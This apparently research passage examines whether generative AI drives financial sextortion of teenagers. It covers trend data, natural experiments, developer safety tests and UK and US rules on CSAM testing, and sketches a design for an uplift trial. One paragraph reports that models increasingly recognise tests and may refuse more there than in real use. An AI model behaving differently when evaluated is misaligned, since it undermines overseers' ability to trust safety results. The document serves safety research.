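The week-long chat and the 15-minute exchange involved only adults, so their results could overstate or understate how easily a chatbot would deceive teenagers. A 14-year-old may trust an attentive stranger more quickly than a university student would, but may also have spent more time with chatbots and so notice sooner that the stranger writes like one.

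## Trends over time and natural experiments

US records contain very little financial sextortion before 2022. At a 2025 webinar hosted by the nonprofit Children and Screens, the cybercrime researcher Paul Raffile said there were 139 reported cases involving minors in 2021. NCMEC received 10,731 reports in 2022 and two and a half times as many in 2023. Generative AI reached the public during this surge, so people could easily assume it was the cause.

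### The surge began before the tools

Thorn dates the wave of sextortion reports to the beginning of 2022 and attributes it largely to financial cases. The first popular image generator that anyone could download and run came out later, in August 2022, and ChatGPT followed at the end of November.

The count for 2021 may be too low, because NCMEC was not yet tracking financial sextortion. But the increase still starts in early 2022 in Thorn's data, which include older reports that nobody labelled as sextortion at the time.

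Thorn's data also show how a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Sextortion reports averaged 559 a week over the two years from August 2021 and 812 a week in the second of those years, so they must have averaged about 306 a week in the first. A researcher who compared the year before the image generator's release with the year after would find an increase of about 165%, but reports had already been climbing for seven months when the generator was released.

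| Year | Growth in financial sextortion reports to NCMEC | AI tools at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | From very few to 10,731 | Popular image generators in the second half, ChatGPT for one month |
| 2023 | 149% | Nudify sites with over 24 million monthly visitors |
| 2024 | About 35% | Realistic AI video still rare |
| 2025 | About 37% | Realistic AI video common, chatbots far more capable |

Reports grew fastest in percentage terms when generative AI tools were new and fairly weak. This is only slight evidence against AI as the main driver, because percentage growth tends to fall as a count gets larger. The yearly count still rose by nearly 40,000 after 2022, to 50,000. AI did not start the surge, but the dates do not show whether it contributed to the later growth.

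### How much fabricated images could explain

A rough calculation can bound how much of the rise in reports was due to fabricated images. The yearly count rose by about 23,300 between 2023 and 2025. If 13% of the 2025 reports involved an AI fake, as in Thorn's 2024 survey, and none of those victims would otherwise have received a threat, fakes would explain 6,500 reports, or 28% of the rise. If the share was instead 2%, the proportion of reports in which victims mention AI, fakes would explain 1,000 reports, or 4% of the rise.

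Some of these offenders would have used a borrowed photo or a bluff instead, which makes the true contribution smaller. The contribution could be larger if fakes have become more common since 2024 or if many victims do not recognise them. The calculation also leaves out conversational agents, because nobody knows what share of cases involves them.

### Other causes of the rise

Organised groups moved into sextortion over the same years, and beginners learned from friends. Shared know-how can produce rapid growth without new technology. If every scammer taught one friend a year, the number of scammers would double annually. Some platforms have also failed to enforce their own rules against sharing tips for scammers, according to the Associated Press's *As teen sextortion surges, US tech companies’ choices make abuse harder* (2026).

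Easier cross-border payment is another possible cause, since scammers in Nigeria collect money through gift cards and other people's PayPal accounts. PayPal told AP that it invests extensively in disrupting suspicious activity and that it had deleted three such accounts, which AP identified, shortly after they were created, the Daily Sitka Sentinel reports. AP's findings explain how the crime works across borders, but they do not establish that cross-border payment has become easier since 2021, as it would need to have done to explain the crime's growth.

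Growth in the online population explains less of the rise in financial sextortion reports than of the rise in child exploitation reports in general. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) found that child exploitation reports had grown linearly for a decade, largely because the number of social media accounts had grown, and found no statistically relevant effect of the Covid-19 pandemic. Financial sextortion reports rose almost fivefold between 2022 and 2025, much faster than the number of teenagers online could have grown.

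Victims may also have become more willing to report. NCMEC received more than 5,700 reports of all kinds directly from victims in 2025, over twice as many as in 2024. The REPORT Act probably also raised the number of company reports.

### Encryption hides offenders and lowers the counts

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, which protects users' privacy but prevents the platform from scanning messages for abuse. Meta finished making this encryption the default on Facebook Messenger in 2024. According to NCMEC, the spread of encryption contributed to a 19% drop in reports of CSAM that year.

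Encryption may therefore increase the number of victims, because offenders are less likely to be caught, while reducing the number of cases that companies see. If sextortion rose by 50% and a third of all cases moved to apps that report nothing, the number of reported cases would not change.

Financial sextortion reports rose by about a third in the same year that overall reports fell. One likely reason is that a sextortion victim knows about the crime and can report it, whereas two adults who exchange abuse images will not report each other. Encryption should therefore hide sextortion less than it hides other abuse. It still hides some because many victims tell nobody, and moderators may see only the messages a victim forwards.

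Meta told the Associated Press that the whole industry was moving towards encryption, and that it made the change only after developing new safety features, including better reporting tools, monitoring for suspicious behaviour patterns, and blocking suspect accounts from finding teenagers. A former Meta employee who worked on safety said the company knew encryption would affect child safety but decided it could reduce the risks. Meta's platforms filed nearly 11 million reports in 2025, about half of all company reports to NCMEC, so a design change at Meta can shift the national total.

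Complaints from victims give a different picture of where the crime happens. *Instagram and WhatsApp lead in sextortion reports, iMessage is weaponized against teenagers* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that Instagram and WhatsApp topped the Australian regulator's list of sextortion complaints, and that offenders also targeted teenagers through iMessage and Snapchat. Some encrypted platforms report little or nothing to NCMEC, which says that many offenders now move conversations to such apps more quickly. Researchers would have to rely on surveys and victims' reports to follow the trend on these apps.

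Instagram provided a natural experiment in the other direction when it dropped end-to-end encryption on 8 May 2026. However, the feature had been optional and available only in some regions (Sifaoui, 2026, *Built to fail*), and Meta said that very few people used it, so its removal could hardly have changed the number of victims much.

Messenger's switch to encryption affected many more people. If Meta switched accounts over gradually, it could compare users who already had encryption with similar users who did not yet have it. Only Meta has the data for this comparison.

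### What happened when TikTok allowed images in messages

TikTok began letting people send pictures in direct messages in late August 2025, rolling the feature out over several weeks (The Hans India, *TikTok Expands DMs with Voice Memos and Image Sharing for All Users*, 2025). Users aged 16 and over could share up to nine images or videos at a time, according to Gulf News' *New TikTok features*. Reports of financial sextortion on TikTok then "skyrocketed", according to AP, which obtained the data from the Canadian hotline Cybertip.ca.

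This is some of the best evidence that platform design affects sextortion, because the date of the change is known and it is easy to see how it could help offenders. TikTok US replied that it reminds users to share images only with people they trust, and that its messages are less attractive to criminals because they are not end-to-end encrypted. TikTok also prevented users from sending an image as their first message and blocked nude images for users aged 16 to 18, according to Swipe Insight's *TikTok adds voice notes and image sharing to direct messages* (2025). A teenager who had given a false age could have avoided the block.

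Reports naming one platform can jump even if the number of victims stays the same. Offenders who used to move boys from TikTok to Snapchat to get a picture may have started staying on TikTok, and the boys would then name TikTok in their reports. Researchers could check this against Cybertip.ca's reports for all platforms over the same months. They would also need the number of TikTok reports before the change, since an increase from 5 to 50 would add less to the national total than one from 500 to 1,000.

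If the jump is real, it suggests that many offenders still wanted real pictures in late 2025, because those who fabricate pictures have less need for image messages. But offenders could also have used the feature to show victims a fake. Knowing what kind of image each report involved would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Patterns that AI would leave

Even without a sudden change to study, researchers can look for patterns that AI would cause and other factors would not. Fabricated images should increase the share of victims who never sent a picture and reduce the share who were moved to a second platform by offenders. An increase in organised crime alone would produce more victims of the same kind as before.

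The share of victims who sent nothing can also rise if schools persuade teenagers not to send nude pictures, because the remaining victims will more often be ones whom an offender threatened with something else. Researchers should therefore look at the number of victims who sent nothing as well as their share.

Wyss and colleagues expect AI to leave the payment stage unchanged, which makes that stage a useful check. If offenders switched to a new payment method at the same time as cases with fabricated images increased, a different group of offenders with different habits might have become active.

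If nudify tools, which are mostly used on images of women, were driving the growth in financial sextortion, the share of victims who are girls and women should rise. But boys still made up nearly all of Report Remove's blackmail cases in 2025, so these tools are probably not the main cause.

Chatbots should make the biggest difference where offenders do not speak the local language. Researchers could compare the growth of financial sextortion in Hungary or Finland with its growth in English-speaking countries, before and after chatbots became good at Hungarian or Finnish. Ordinary translation software already existed, so the comparison would measure only what chatbots added to it.

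Cybertip.ca has warned of a rise in AI fakes. If it has recorded for several years whether each victim had sent an image, it could already test the first of these predictions.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The difference-in-differences method compares the change in a place where something happened with the change in a place where it did not. Suppose Country A bans nudify tools and Country B does not. The invented numbers below show sextortion cases per 100,000 teenagers in the year before and the year after the ban.

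| Type of case (invented numbers) | A before | A after | B before | B after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated image | 10 | 6 | 8 | 14 | −10 |
| All other cases | 40 | 48 | 32 | 38 | +2 |
| Total | 50 | 54 | 40 | 52 | −8 |

Sextortion rose in Country A after the ban, from 50 to 54, so the ban looks like a failure. But it rose by 12 in Country B. If Country A would also have risen by 12 without the ban, it would have reached 62, so the ban prevented 8 cases:

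(54 − 50) − (52 − 40) = −8

The upper rows help measure uplift. The ban prevented 10 cases with fabricated images, but other cases rose by 2 more than expected, perhaps because some offenders went back to borrowed photos. About 8 of the 10 cases therefore depended on the tool. Counting only the cases with fabricated images would overstate the tool's effect.

This comparison assumes that the two countries would have changed by the same amount without the ban. Researchers usually check whether their figures rose and fell together in earlier years. The result also depends on whether change is measured in absolute or percentage terms. Country B rose by 30%, and the same percentage rise would have taken Country A to 65, making the estimated effect −11.

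Publicity around a ban could also lead more victims in Country A to report, which would hide part of the ban's effect. And trends in two countries can diverge by chance, so a real study would need many more countries.

### The Take It Down Act and the one causal study

The US Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025. It makes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, or threatening to do so, a federal crime, even if the images are computer-generated. It also requires platforms to remove such images when a victim asks. The Act is a weak test of what nudify tools add to sextortion, because it does not ban the tools and extortion was already illegal. It might still help victims by making the threat less frightening, if they know that platforms have to remove the images.

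No published study appears to have estimated the effect of AI, or of a law on AI, on sextortion. The closest is *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, which examined whether people shared and requested fewer fabricated sexual images after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025 and a major website for such images shut down a week later.

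The study followed three other websites for 48 weeks. To estimate what would have happened in each site's section for fabricated images without the two events, it used a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of the site's other pornographic sections that had closely tracked that section before the law.

Activity rose instead of falling. On one site, the section for fakes received about 737 more posts a week and 111 more new contributors than its synthetic control. On another, posts tagged as AI-generated rose by 103 a week above the control, while posts tagged as fakes showed no clear change. On the third, an anonymous forum, the section for requests received about 3,294 more posts a week. The researchers read a sample of 1,000 opening posts there and classified 86% as requests for a fabricated image, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

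To test whether chance could explain these gaps, the study repeated the analysis for each ordinary section as if the law had targeted it. On the first site, the section for fakes diverged more than the other 26, which gives a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037. The anonymous forum had only 10 sections to compare, so its p-value could not be lower than 0.1, however large the jump.

The study is good evidence that the two events did not quickly suppress fabricated images on these sites, but weaker evidence that they caused the increase. AI image tools were improving throughout 2025, which would have increased posts of AI images but not of ordinary pornography, and the synthetic control cannot remove that difference. On the first site, the increase also began in mid-March, around a deadline for websites to assess the risk of illegal content under Britain's Online Safety Act. The anonymous forum had been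 offline for much of April.

The data end in September 2025, but platforms had until May 2026 to set up the removal process that the Act requires. The study therefore tested the effects of the law's announcement and the loss of one website, not the effects of takedowns. A follow-up could cover takedowns, though activity on public forums would still reveal little about blackmail.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

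The EU ban is a better natural experiment because it targets the tools. It is part of the AI Act and also covers AI-generated CSAM. It began to apply on 2 December 2026, which is too recent for it to have produced any results.

Researchers would first have to check whether the ban made nudify tools harder to use in the EU, for example by measuring visits to the sites from EU countries. If visits did not fall, a flat sextortion count would not show whether the tools contribute to sextortion.

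The offender's location is a bigger problem. A man in Côte d'Ivoire can use a nudify site outside the EU to threaten a boy in France, and the ban may not affect him at all. It is more likely to affect a French boy who wants to blackmail a classmate. Fabricated-image cases should therefore fall more among local offenders than among offenders abroad, and researchers could use the cases with offenders abroad as a comparison group within the same country.

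If an operator responds to the ban by closing its site everywhere, fabricated images will also become rarer in Britain, and a comparison with Britain will understate the ban's effect. Some operators may also have acted early, since the amendment containing the ban came into force in July 2026, according to The National Law Review. The "before" period should therefore end by then.

US state laws offer more variation, because states passed them at different times. There are almost 50, with varying protections, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, and local lawsuits have also targeted nudify apps. But the laws that criminalise making AI images do not clearly specify whether the creator is the user, the app or the company that built the model. Researchers would have to sort the laws by whom they bind before comparing states.

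For any of these studies, hotlines would need to record the month, the victim's country, the offender's likely location, whether the victim had sent an image, and what kind of image the offender used. A single national hotline may have too few cases. Report Remove received 394 reports of blackmail in 2025, and if 2% of them involved an AI fake, that would be about eight a year. If a ban halved that number, researchers could not distinguish the drop from chance. European hotlines would have to pool their records and classify them in the same way. They can still reconstruct the period before the ban from old reports, as Thorn and NCMEC did for 2020 to 2023.

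## What AI developers test now and what the law lets them test

A natural experiment can show an AI tool's effect only after offenders have had time to use it. Developers try to find dangers before release, and they publish many of their results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. For a few harms, such as cyberattacks, they test how capable the model is, but for most crimes against individuals they mainly test whether it refuses to help.

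### Harms that have a capability threshold

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated a safety framework, according to Bengio and colleagues. Companies use these frameworks to describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. They usually name a few dangerous capabilities, set a threshold for each, and commit to extra safeguards once a model reaches one. Most of these commitments are voluntary.

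A threshold can change how a company releases a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by encrypting its copies of the model and monitoring every task that used tools. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also planned to let only a group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work at first.

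Sextortion does not fit the criteria in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, under which OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sextortion is plausible and measurable, but it is an old crime, and offenders harm people one at a time.

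Of the capabilities that AI companies track, manipulation is the closest to sextortion, but companies disagree about whether to track it. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in that same version and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 and uses experiments on investments, policy and health to help assess it. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale.

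Anthropic also has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it tests for with simulated influence campaigns. It reports that a "helpful-only" variant of its Mythos 5.1 model, trained not to refuse, scored within the range for the second tier of this threshold. Without such a variant, testers could mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. The company cautions that the test appears saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the results to distinguish between them.

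Influence campaigns share some tasks with financial sextortion, such as managing fake profiles. But a campaign tries to shift the opinions of many people, whereas a sextortion offender has to get one frightened person to pay. A high score on an influence-campaign test is a reason to test for sextortion separately, but it is weak evidence of how that test would turn out.

Even for cyberattacks, many tests are not strictly uplift evaluations. One of Anthropic's system cards lists four cyber capability tests, including one on a version of the Firefox browser. Such a test can measure what a model can do, but it has no baseline for what people can do without the model. Biological weapons are the main area in which developers have run trials that compare people with and without a model.

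### Tests of child safety

OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT treats users under 18 appropriately. The tests cover sexual content, emotional reliance, self-harm, eating disorders, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, and Astra did better than its predecessor in all six areas. In sextortion, the teenager is usually the person the user is deceiving or threatening, so a model could pass all of these tests and still help the offender.

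Another of OpenAI's tests is closer to what a test for sextortion would need. It uses conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent, but the whole conversation does. Sextortion conversations with a chatbot often follow this pattern, because the friendly messages come first. OpenAI describes the test only for self-harm and violence, but developers could use the same method for blackmail.

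Anthropic's system card that reports the cyber tests covers child safety in a chapter on safeguards and harmlessness, separate from the capability tests. In June 2026, Anthropic said its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models had "room for improvement in some areas of child safety". The company largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, the instructions the model receives before each conversation on that site. Businesses that build apps on the model write their own instructions, so this fix would not automatically protect people from an offender who uses one of those apps. Anthropic said it was also working on the problem in training for future models.

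A month later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests that included child safety. This comparison does not measure uplift. If a new model refuses the same requests as the old one but writes much more convincing conversation, an offender gets more help from the new model on the requests that both accept.

Image generators have other safeguards. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for ChatGPT Images 2.6 and a separate card for a CSAM classifier, a program that sorts images and can stop illegal ones from reaching the user. The classifier's accuracy is useful to know, but we can't infer from it what the offender would have used instead.

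### What a refusal rate leaves out

Public benchmarks mostly measure refusals too. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests a model with thousands of prompts in 12 categories and grades it on how often its answers break the benchmark's rules. The categories include child sexual exploitation, sex-related crimes and non-violent crimes. Sextortion could fall under any of these, so a model might handle it poorly and still get a good overall grade.

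AgentHarm, which the company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released in 2024, contains 110 basic tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment, and gives the model simulated tools to carry them out. A model can lose points for starting a harmful task, and its harm score rises as it completes more of the steps. This helps distinguish a model that only agrees to help from one that can do the task. But AgentHarm has no comparison group of people working without the model, so it does not measure uplift either.

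An example with invented numbers shows how misleading a refusal rate can be. Suppose researchers want to know whether either of two models helps an offender who speaks no Finnish keep conversations going with Finnish speakers. Adult volunteers play the targets, and the researchers compare each model with an ordinary translation website.

| Invented result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful requests refused | 100% | 60% |
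| Conversations kept going with the website | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Conversations kept going with the model | 12 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Uplift | 7 conversations | None |

Model A refuses any request that mentions blackmail, but it writes excellent friendly messages. Model B often agrees to help with blackmail, but its Finnish is no better than the website's. A refusal test would rank Model A as safer, even though only Model A helps the offender do more.

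Model A's behavior is not necessarily a flaw, because a language student might ask for exactly the same messages, and a model that refused them would be much less useful. OpenAI and Anthropic both check for needless refusals for this reason. Refusing the open requests still stops careless offenders and those who want help with the threat itself.

A high refusal rate can also overstate how safe a model is, because an offender can keep trying. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, an offender who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting help at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request is likely to refuse a similar one. To account for repeated attempts, OpenAI runs tests in which an automated attacker adapts to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful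 help in any attempt.

Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a model may refuse more often in a researcher's test than when an offender uses it.

### Comparing the added risk of images and conversations

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a framework for judging marginal risk, the risk a model adds, in their 2024 paper on open foundation models, which anyone can download and adapt. Researchers using it identify the threat, the size of the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence of added risk, how easily people can defend against that added risk, and the assumptions behind their answer. The framework also works for models that a company runs on its own computers.

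For sextortion, fabricated images and conversational agents get quite different answers:

| Question | Fabricated images | Conversational agents |
|---|---|---|
| What is the threat? | An offender makes a nude picture of someone who never sent one | An agent talks to targets until they send a picture or pay |
| What could offenders already do? | Borrow a photo, edit one, use older software or bluff | Chat in person, copy old messages and use translation software |
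| What defences already exist? | Nudity filters, takedown services and warnings | Account blocks, user reports and warnings |
| What is the evidence of added risk? | Lower cost and greater realism, with little known about compliance | Success in winning trust in experiments, but none on sextortion |
| How easy is the added risk to defend against? | Fairly easy on a company's own service, hard on an offender's computer | Hard, because most of the conversation looks innocent |
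| What does the answer depend on? | Whether victims fear a fake as much as a real picture | Whether trust built in experiments carries over to the crime |

A developer can decide to block its image generator from undressing real people without their consent even if it has no precise measure of uplift, because few users have a legitimate reason to ask for this. Safeguards on conversation are harder to decide on because they would also affect people who want help with translation, dating or making friends. A company that knew how much its model helps people commit sextortion could better judge whether those safeguards justify the burden on other users.

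### Should uplift evaluations cover more than weapons?

The argument for extending safety frameworks to sextortion begins with how common it is. More than a million American teenagers have been victims, so a 1% increase due to AI would mean at least 10,000 more. No single case comes close to the catastrophes these frameworks describe, but a framework that considers only one event at a time will miss harm that adds up across thousands of cases.

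Offenders also need little skill, so many people could make use of a helpful model. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes how single applications now do what used to take several tools, so users need no technical expertise. Someone who wants to blackmail a classmate needs only a phone and a photo, whereas very few people could build a biological weapon even with good instructions, because they would also need materials and laboratory experience.

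But the low skill requirement also weakens the argument, because a better model may add little if offenders can already commit the crime easily. The Nigerian students whom AP and FRONTLINE interviewed learned blackmail from friends, and nudify tools are cheap and plentiful. An offender whom one company turns away can run a free model with no safeguards on his own computer. The company's uplift evaluation might then find a large effect compared with no AI, but almost none compared with the free model.

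Generative AI may help financial sextortion offenders mainly by letting them run many conversations at once, rather than by making them more skilled. An uplift evaluation could measure that, but developers could not simply copy a weapons test that scores how well a novice completes a difficult task.

Another objection is that safety frameworks exist to prevent catastrophes. Extra categories would compete for the same staff and budget, and the safeguards attached to the thresholds could be out of proportion to the harm. A company that restricted a model to approved testers because it writes good flirtatious messages would keep it from millions of people to reduce crime slightly. If every common crime had a threshold, companies might also set the thresholds so high that no model ever reached them.

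That is a good argument against giving sextortion a catastrophic-risk threshold, but a weaker one against measuring uplift. A company could measure uplift and respond to a bad result with a less drastic step, such as better monitoring of accounts that run many romantic conversations. OpenAI already uses its tests for teenage users this way. They affect how the model behaves but don't determine whether anyone may use it.

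Messaging platforms and payment firms may also be better placed than AI developers to stop the crime. A platform can see that one account has contacted hundreds of teenage boys, and a payment firm can see many small transfers from strangers. Either could act against an offender without knowing whether he uses AI. The jump in reports after TikTok allowed images in messages suggests that platform design matters a lot.

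Payment firms cannot stop coercive sextortion, and blocking offenders does not show how a model helps them. Only the developer can test a model before release, including a version that does not refuse requests. If those tests found that agents mainly helped offenders run more conversations, platforms would know to look for accounts with unusually many conversations.

Uplift evaluations seem most worthwhile for conversational agents from the leading companies. Their models may be much better at conversation than the free alternatives, and nobody has measured how much that would help a blackmailer. Blackmailers can already do a lot with fabricated images without these companies' models, so for images the money would probably do more good spent on blocking misuse and studying how victims respond to fakes.

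### When a test would produce illegal images

Developers who want to test whether a model can generate CSAM face a legal obstacle that weapons testers mostly do not. In the UK, creating or possessing the material is a crime in any context, so a researcher who got a model to generate it would have broken the law. IWF (2025) pointed out that this applied even if testers produced the images inadvertently.

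According to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, most companies have relied on indirect and imperfect methods. For example, a developer can check how well its safeguards block sexual images of adults and assume they work equally well for children. If that assumption is wrong, the developer may not find out until an offender uses the model.

The legal barriers to testing extend to images of adults. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* says that companies were blocked from testing for CSAM, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, or faced significant legal risk if they did, and so could not identify when their safeguards failed.

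#### What UK law now permits

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers the power to create a legal defence for authorised testers. These testers could check whether someone had built a tool to make illegal material, or whether people could use an ordinary tool to make it. They could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

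The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but it does not protect a tester until ministers have made regulations, Parliament has approved them, and ministers have authorised that tester. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, withdraw it, and charge fees to recover their costs. The regulations may make it a crime, punishable by a fine, for a tester to break the conditions.

AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations. It is working with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, on rules to keep the material from leaking and to protect the wellbeing of the researchers. The need to protect researchers limits how much testing anyone can do in practice, because somebody may have to look at the results.

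The law restricts tests of conversation less than tests of images. A researcher can study whether an agent wins the trust of adult volunteers without creating any illegal material. But UK law also prohibits possession of a "paedophile manual", which the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet defines as an item containing advice or guidance about abusing children sexually. If a model answered a tester's question with such guidance, the saved answer might count as a manual. The new defence can cover this offence too, so authorised testers could study harmful advice as well as images.

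An authorised CSAM test would still miss much of what matters for sextortion. It would show whether a model can make an illegal image, but not whether an offender could have made an equally convincing one elsewhere or whether a victim would pay. It might also neglect boys, who are most of the reported victims of financial sextortion. Of the illegal AI images that IWF assessed in 2025, 97% showed girls, so a test based on known material would mostly use images of girls.

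#### Tools built for abuse

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a generator designed for CSAM, punishable by up to five years in prison. This offence had not taken effect by July 2026. The government says the offence is aimed at offenders who adapt models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers whose models other people misuse.

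Making or supplying a nudify tool, meaning one for fabricating intimate images, has been a separate offence since 29 June 2026, punishable by up to three years in prison. Defendants can avoid conviction if they prove they took all reasonable steps to stop people from using the tool without the consent of the person depicted. That gives companies whose products might fall under the law a reason to test them and keep the results.

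#### Limits of voluntary testing

The new power allows organisations to test models but does not require developers to submit them. Rani Govender of the child-protection charity NSPCC welcomed the reform but said testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Under a voluntary scheme, the most responsible companies are likely to volunteer first, and the operator of a nudify site has no reason to volunteer at all.

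Even mandatory tests before release would miss some misuse, because people can adapt a model after downloading it. AISI acknowledges this, and its safety protocol with Thorn also covers the platforms that host models. The institute announced a criminal misuse team with the Home Office in February 2025 and is mapping how offenders create, exchange and use AI-generated CSAM. That work could also show where blackmail enters the process, although AISI does not describe it as a study of sextortion.

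#### The United States

US federal law prohibits producing or possessing CSAM, including computer-generated images that look like photographs of real children, and appears to have no general exemption for AI testers. It offers a defence to someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys or reports them, but a systematic test could exceed that limit in its first few minutes.

The PROACTIV AI Data Act, which two senators introduced in 2025, would encourage developers to screen their training data for known CSAM and would limit their liability if they did. This would help companies that find abuse images in their training data, as Amazon did, but it would not let them check whether a finished model can generate new abuse images.

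British authorisation gives no protection under US law. An American company that wanted to use the UK scheme would probably have to run the tests in Britain, keep the images there, and send only the findings to the United States.

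## How to design an uplift evaluation for sextortion

Uplift trials are most developed in biology. The same method could measure how much an AI system helps people commit sextortion, but the tasks and outcomes would have to change.

### How a biological uplift trial works

The largest trial in a physical laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use leading AI models and the internet. The other 76 could use only the internet, on laptops that blocked AI tools. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so if one group does better, researchers can attribute the difference to the AI.

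Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who scored the samples did not know whether each came from the group with AI or the group without it. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

The AI group did better on some other measures. More of them succeeded in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although chance could explain that gap. They also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step.

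A second trial found a much larger effect on computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

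Sextortion is almost entirely digital, but this is only a weak reason to expect more uplift than in a laboratory. The novices in the second trial lacked expert knowledge that AI could supply, and chatting with a stranger requires much less expert knowledge.

### What goes wrong in these trials

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. So few people in either group finished them that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result is therefore weak evidence against uplift.

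*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares past studies, including two even smaller laboratory trials, one with eight participants and one with ten.

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Several problems the interviewees described would also affect a sextortion trial. Participants always know whether they have AI, so their expectations may change how they perform. People in the comparison group may secretly use AI, as four of the 76 in the laboratory trial admitted to doing occasionally. The model can also change without notice. One interviewee had seen a model start refusing more requests while the team was still designing its experiment.

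*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which piloted a laboratory protocol with volunteers, argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do instead of aiming for statistical power, since regulators are not waiting for a single yes-or-no answer. Detailed description would be valuable for sextortion, where nobody yet knows how an offender would divide the work with an AI agent. But a developer deciding whether to add a safeguard also needs to know roughly how large the effect is, and ten transcripts cannot show that. A trial large enough to estimate the effect can also provide the detailed description if the researchers keep the chat logs.

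### Choosing an offender and a stage

An evaluation has to specify which kind of offender it studies. The lone novice is the easiest to study. Researchers can recruit adults with no experience of sales or fraud, give each a laptop, and see how they do with and without AI. An organised group is harder to study because its members can share software. Researchers would have to assign whole teams to work with or without AI and count each team as a single participant.

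For sextortion by an abusive partner or classmate, a test of image generators would be more useful than a test of winning a stranger's trust, which would reveal almost nothing about these offenders. The image test could measure how convincing a picture someone with no editing skills can make of a person they know, and how long it takes.

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) offers a starting point. The team, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested 14 language models on romance scams, impersonation of company executives and identity theft. For each crime, they wrote requests to represent three kinds of offender: a person without technical skills, a person with them, and an organised group. The type of offender made little difference to how much help the models gave. But no offenders or stand-ins took part,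 so the test measured the models' responses without measuring how much different people would gain from them.

The researchers also divided fraud into six stages, from planning to scaling up, and wrote separate requests for each. A trial with human participants would have to be narrower. It would be best to start with contact and winning trust, because those conversations are mostly friendly and a harmless version can closely resemble them. An ethics committee would be unlikely to approve any good substitute for the threat stage.

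Testing a model at one stage of sextortion doesn't show whether it helps at the others. A model that didn't help people win a victim's trust could still help them fabricate an image.

### Building a realistic baseline

For conversation, the comparison group should have ordinary messaging apps, translation software and the ability to copy and paste. For images, it should have a photo editor and older face-swapping software.

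Offenders also learn from friends, so a trial that leaves out this shared know-how would exaggerate uplift. Researchers should not hand out blackmail scripts, but they could give every participant the same short guide to the harmless task, written by someone good at it, such as an experienced charity fundraiser. If AI mainly repeats the guide's advice, the trial will correctly show little uplift.

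It is harder to decide whether the comparison group should have AI, because offenders can already use free models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned, on paper, how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Some used an early version of Beam, the company's new model, and others used Kimi K3, an existing model. The Beam group scored lower, which suggests that releasing Beam would add little to what people could already get from Kimi K3.

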